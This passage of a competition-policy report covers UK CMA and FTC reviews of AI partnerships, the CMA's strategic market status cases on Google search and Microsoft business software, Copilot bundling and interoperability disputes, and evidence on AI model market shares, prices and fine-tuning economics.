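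OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's potential leverage over five critical inputs. By then OpenAI wanted changes to the partnership, so its later account may have been partly a bargaining position. The CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies.

There was also evidence of OpenAI's independence. It had raised money from new investors, found other sources of computing power and pursued its own commercial deals, including an agreement with Apple that Microsoft did not, in the end, object to. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. The merger rules did not apply because the level of control had not changed.

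So the CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition, and it wrote that its conclusion was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise". It also closed its reviews of the Mistral deal and the two Anthropic deals without assessing their effects on competition. Inflection was the only deal the CMA cleared after looking at the effects, finding no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

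The timing of the inquiry also mattered. The CMA chose not to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, or in early 2023, when the CMA thought Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. It asked for comments in December 2023, but the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that it did not formally launch the inquiry until the day before its decision. The relationship had kept changing in the meantime, and the changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft helped persuade the CMA that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

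### How far exclusivity loosened

On 21 January 2025, four days after the FTC published its staff report, Microsoft announced new terms with OpenAI. They replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first and could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This made the Stargate Project possible, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on infrastructure for OpenAI.

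These terms ease two of the FTC's concerns. OpenAI could add another supplier if it faced a shortage or poor service, and other suppliers could win some of the business of one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. But OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft remained the only company that could supply computing power for OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build its models into their products. The exclusivity therefore loosened more for making models than for selling them to other businesses. The announced changes did not affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

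Anthropic moved closer to Amazon in November 2024, when Amazon invested its second $4 billion and became Anthropic's primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic said it would train future models on Amazon's chips, and FTC staff cited a press report that this could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds later. But Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google were not exclusive when the CMA examined them, so Anthropic started with more choice than OpenAI.

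These were the terms in early 2025, and OpenAI was already planning a restructuring that could change Microsoft's stake and rights again.

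## Search, office software and model use: evidence from downstream markets

When the CMA published its 2024 update, most of the markets it worried about had barely formed. Two years later, Google was putting AI-generated answers above its search results, and Microsoft was selling an AI assistant to the millions of people who already used its office software. These markets are a test of the CMA's warning that powerful firms might use their existing products to steer customers towards particular AI services.

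### How a firm gets strategic market status

The UK's digital markets regime came into force in January 2025. The CMA designates a firm only for a particular digital activity, such as general search. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) sets out the tests for designation. The activity must have a link to the UK, the firm's turnover must exceed a threshold, and the firm must have substantial and entrenched market power as well as a position of strategic significance. A firm can have a position of strategic significance because of its size, the number of other businesses that rely on it, its ability to extend its power into other activities, or its influence over how others behave.

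The CMA normally has nine months to decide, and it must look at least five years ahead. It therefore can't easily leave out AI, because a firm's power may not count as entrenched if new technology is likely to weaken it.

Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules that must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It does not imply wrongdoing or, by itself, change how the firm must behave. The CMA must consult the public on each rule and show that it is proportionate, but it does not have to prove that harm has already happened. It may hold off on imposing rules if the firm offers voluntary changes that would work faster. If a further investigation finds an adverse effect on competition, the CMA can also order remedies called pro-competition interventions.

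### Where search ends and an assistant begins

The CMA made its first three designations in October 2025, for Google's search business and for Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. More than 90% of general searches in the UK took place on Google.

Deciding which AI products count as search was harder. According to *Getting down to business*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA considered how integrated each product was with Google's search engine. It included AI Overviews (the generated summaries above the links) and AI Mode (which lets people converse with a model inside the search engine). It left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep that under review.

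Leaving Gemini out was defensible, because it faced a strong competitor in ChatGPT, while Google had no comparable challenger in ordinary search. But people ask assistants many of the same questions they ask search engines. If they move from search engines to assistants, rules for search will cover less and less of what Google does with its models.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed a first set of rules for Google search. The rules would require Google to rank results fairly, show users screens that offer a choice of search engine, and let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. The publisher rule addresses a concern the CMA raised in 2023, that a search engine can collect text from sites that might block other developers.

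On 30 October, the CMA (2026) opened a case that raises a similar concern about Meta. Meta's new commercial terms could let it collect content from the websites of businesses that use its services, and use that content in its AI features, without giving those businesses a choice. The CMA is using ordinary competition law because Meta has no SMS designation. Meta paused the terms two days before the case opened, and the CMA has not decided whether they break the law.

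### What a rival to Copilot is up against

Microsoft's productivity software had between 20 and 30 million users in UK organisations in the company's 2025 financial year. On 14 May 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether to designate Microsoft in business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, covers office applications, Windows for personal computers, server operating systems, databases and security software. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

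Copilot Chat, one version of Microsoft's AI assistant, uses the web to answer questions and comes at no extra cost with most business licences. The full Microsoft 365 Copilot costs extra and can also draw on a company's own emails, documents and meetings.

Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported that the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to barriers to switching, including Microsoft's commercial practices and the way its products work together. The CMA has not found that rival AI providers are at a disadvantage to Copilot, but it plans to investigate this further.

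The most detailed complaint comes from a competitor, the Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026). The provider told the CMA that an AI tool for office work is only as useful as the information it can reach, and that in UK companies this information often sits inside Microsoft's products. Microsoft offers access to much of it through its Work IQ service, which connects an assistant to a company's people, documents and messages. According to the provider, a customer may need a Copilot licence before another company's assistant can use Work IQ.

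Suppose, for illustration, that full Copilot and a rival assistant each cost £20 per employee per month. If both have equal access to the company's files, the rival wins the customer by being slightly better. But if the rival needs Work IQ, and Work IQ requires a Copilot licence, the customer must pay £40 for both products to use the rival. The rival must then add at least £20 of value beyond what Copilot already provides. Microsoft would have doubled the price of using its competitor's product without refusing to deal with anyone.

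Bundling works on companies that need only a basic chatbot, because they already have Copilot Chat at no extra charge and any rival has to offer something better. Employees also get used to Copilot Chat, and the provider argued that this leads employers towards the paid version before they have considered alternatives.

Defaults and placement add to this. Copilot appears inside Word, Excel and Teams meetings. Other developers can build add-ons, but the provider said these could not be as visible as Copilot or as easy for a company's administrators to switch on for everyone. The CMA noted in its invitation to comment that such advantages may grow if AI features learn from use.

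Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, is a precedent for the bundling argument. The European Commission was concerned that customers who used Teams alongside a rival tended to settle on one product over time, and that many would choose Teams because it was already installed and seemed free. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams at a suitably lower price and to make Teams work better with competing products. Microsoft has applied the commitments worldwide, but the UK cannot enforce them. Rivals may find it easier to survive alongside Copilot than alongside Teams, because an employee can keep a second chatbot open more easily than a whole company can run two meeting systems.

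### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft (2026) said in its June response to the CMA that Copilot was an optional paid add-on that administrators control. That describes the full version. The rival's bundling complaint is about Copilot Chat, which comes with the licence, so both statements can be true.

The two accounts conflict on interoperability. Microsoft said customers could connect AI products from Google, Anthropic and others through the same technical interfaces Microsoft uses itself. The rival said third parties get inferior ones. It asked the CMA to make Microsoft's own AI products rely only on publicly available interfaces, so that Microsoft would have to improve them for everyone to improve Copilot. If Microsoft's description is accurate, this rule should require few changes from it. The CMA would still have to consider security, because an interface that gives any assistant access to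 a company's emails also creates new ways to steal them.

Microsoft also argued that AI was intensifying competition. It supports open standards developed by Anthropic and Google for connecting assistants to data and to each other. It said small teams could now build software that once needed a large company. To show that customers were free to choose, it noted that 48% of the customers of Okta, which manages employees' logins, used both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But Okta's customers are a poor sample because they have already chosen an independent supplier over Microsoft's own login service.

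Low take-up of the paid product supports Microsoft's position better. In January 2026 the company reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3% of the more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats. If default placement were decisive, a much larger share would have paid by then. However, the figure excludes Copilot Chat, the free version, which can still keep rivals out if customers decide it is good enough.

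Microsoft also opposed the proposed designation. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) summarised Microsoft's argument that the scope was too broad and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power. Google supported the proposal. It sells a competing office suite and cloud, so it has as much at stake as Microsoft.

The investigation does not cover household customers, but a separate consumer-law case shows how bundling can affect them. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Microsoft added Copilot to existing Personal and Family plans from January 2025, and later moved subscribers to a higher price by default. The CMA is examining whether Microsoft's messages about these changes were misleading.

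A company can control office software without having the best model. In March 2026, Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork, which can carry out whole tasks for an employee. Kahn (2026) reported that Microsoft built it on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which makes Anthropic a supplier to Microsoft as well as a competitor. Microsoft has much of the leverage in this relationship because it can buy from several developers and influence which of them reach its customers. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model developer will squeeze the applications that depend on it.

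### Who supplies the models

User numbers are easy to find but hard to compare. Microsoft told the CMA that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users in 2026 and Gemini more than 900 million monthly users. A monthly count includes people who open an assistant only once a month, most of whom a weekly count misses, so ChatGPT probably had the larger audience. Neither figure measures how much people used the assistants or paid for them, and the same person can be counted in both.

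Spending by businesses is closer to what a competition authority would want. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed US companies in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770,

well above the US line of 1,800. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI, 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google, which give at least 2,693. So the market was concentrated in both years, but the leader lost its place within two.

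Menlo has an interest in results that favor Anthropic, and the survey leaves out consumers. It also understates the use of open-weight models, because a company that runs one on its own computers pays the developer nothing. Even so, the change of leader is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early lead in models locks customers in.

The economist Andrey Fradkin studied 2025 data from the model marketplace OpenRouter and found that new models gained most of their users within weeks, and that applications commonly used several models at once. This helps explain why shares can move so quickly. Some new models took customers from competitors while others mainly attracted new demand, which suggests that customers do not see all models as interchangeable. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than a bank or hospital with a long contract would.

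Prices have fallen fast for a given level of ability. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index calculated that a model about as good as GPT-3.5 on the MMLU test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Competition explains only part of this fall, because chips and training methods also improved. The comparison also holds ability fixed at the level of GPT-3.5, while customers soon moved to better models. A developer could charge a high price for its newest model even as the price of older abilities fell. Models that reason at length also use many more tokens for each answer, which can offset a lower price per token.

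The next-best alternative limits that price. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmark scores. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. If a closed developer raised its prices sharply, many customers could switch to an open-weight model about as good as the one they were using three months earlier. Those who cannot use a Chinese model would have to accept a larger gap. Benchmarks may miss differences in reliability, and the comparison excludes models that developers have not released.

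### General and specialised models in use

None of these figures separates general models from specialised ones. A fine-tuned version of Kimi may be listed under Kimi's name, under the name of the company that tuned it, or not at all.

BloombergGPT, the finance model that the CMA cited in 2023, is an early example of a specialist model that a general model soon beat on some financial tasks. Bloomberg's model had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text was financial. It beat open models of similar size on most financial tasks. Later in 2023, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared Bloomberg's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of multi-step questions about company reports, compared with about 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news.

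BloombergGPT kept a small lead over GPT-4 at picking out the names of people, companies and places. Much smaller models fine-tuned for one task also beat GPT-4 at some kinds of information extraction. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against training a large specialised model from scratch than against specialisation itself. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 almost certainly used far more computing power.

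Businesses seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In Menlo's 2024 survey, only 9% of companies' production models were fine-tuned, while about half of the systems used retrieval augmentation. Most firms adapted the model's input and left its parameters unchanged. The survey predates the current generation of models, so it is weak evidence of what companies do now.

Fine-tuning is more attractive when a company repeats the same task many times. Suppose a company spends £100,000 to tune and test a small model that handles a task for 0.1p, while a general model costs 0.3p per task. The small model saves 0.2p each time and pays for itself after 50 million tasks. If the general model's price then halves to 0.15p, the saving drops to 0.05p and the break-even point rises to 200 million tasks. Falling prices for general models therefore make specialised ones harder to justify, unless small models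 get cheaper as well.

Microsoft may be one of the few companies with 200 million similar tasks. It has announced Cowork 1, a model fine-tuned for the tasks people give Copilot Cowork, as a lower-cost option for everyday work. Copilot will still match each task to a suitable model, so a customer might switch between specialised and general models without noticing, and buy both from Microsoft.
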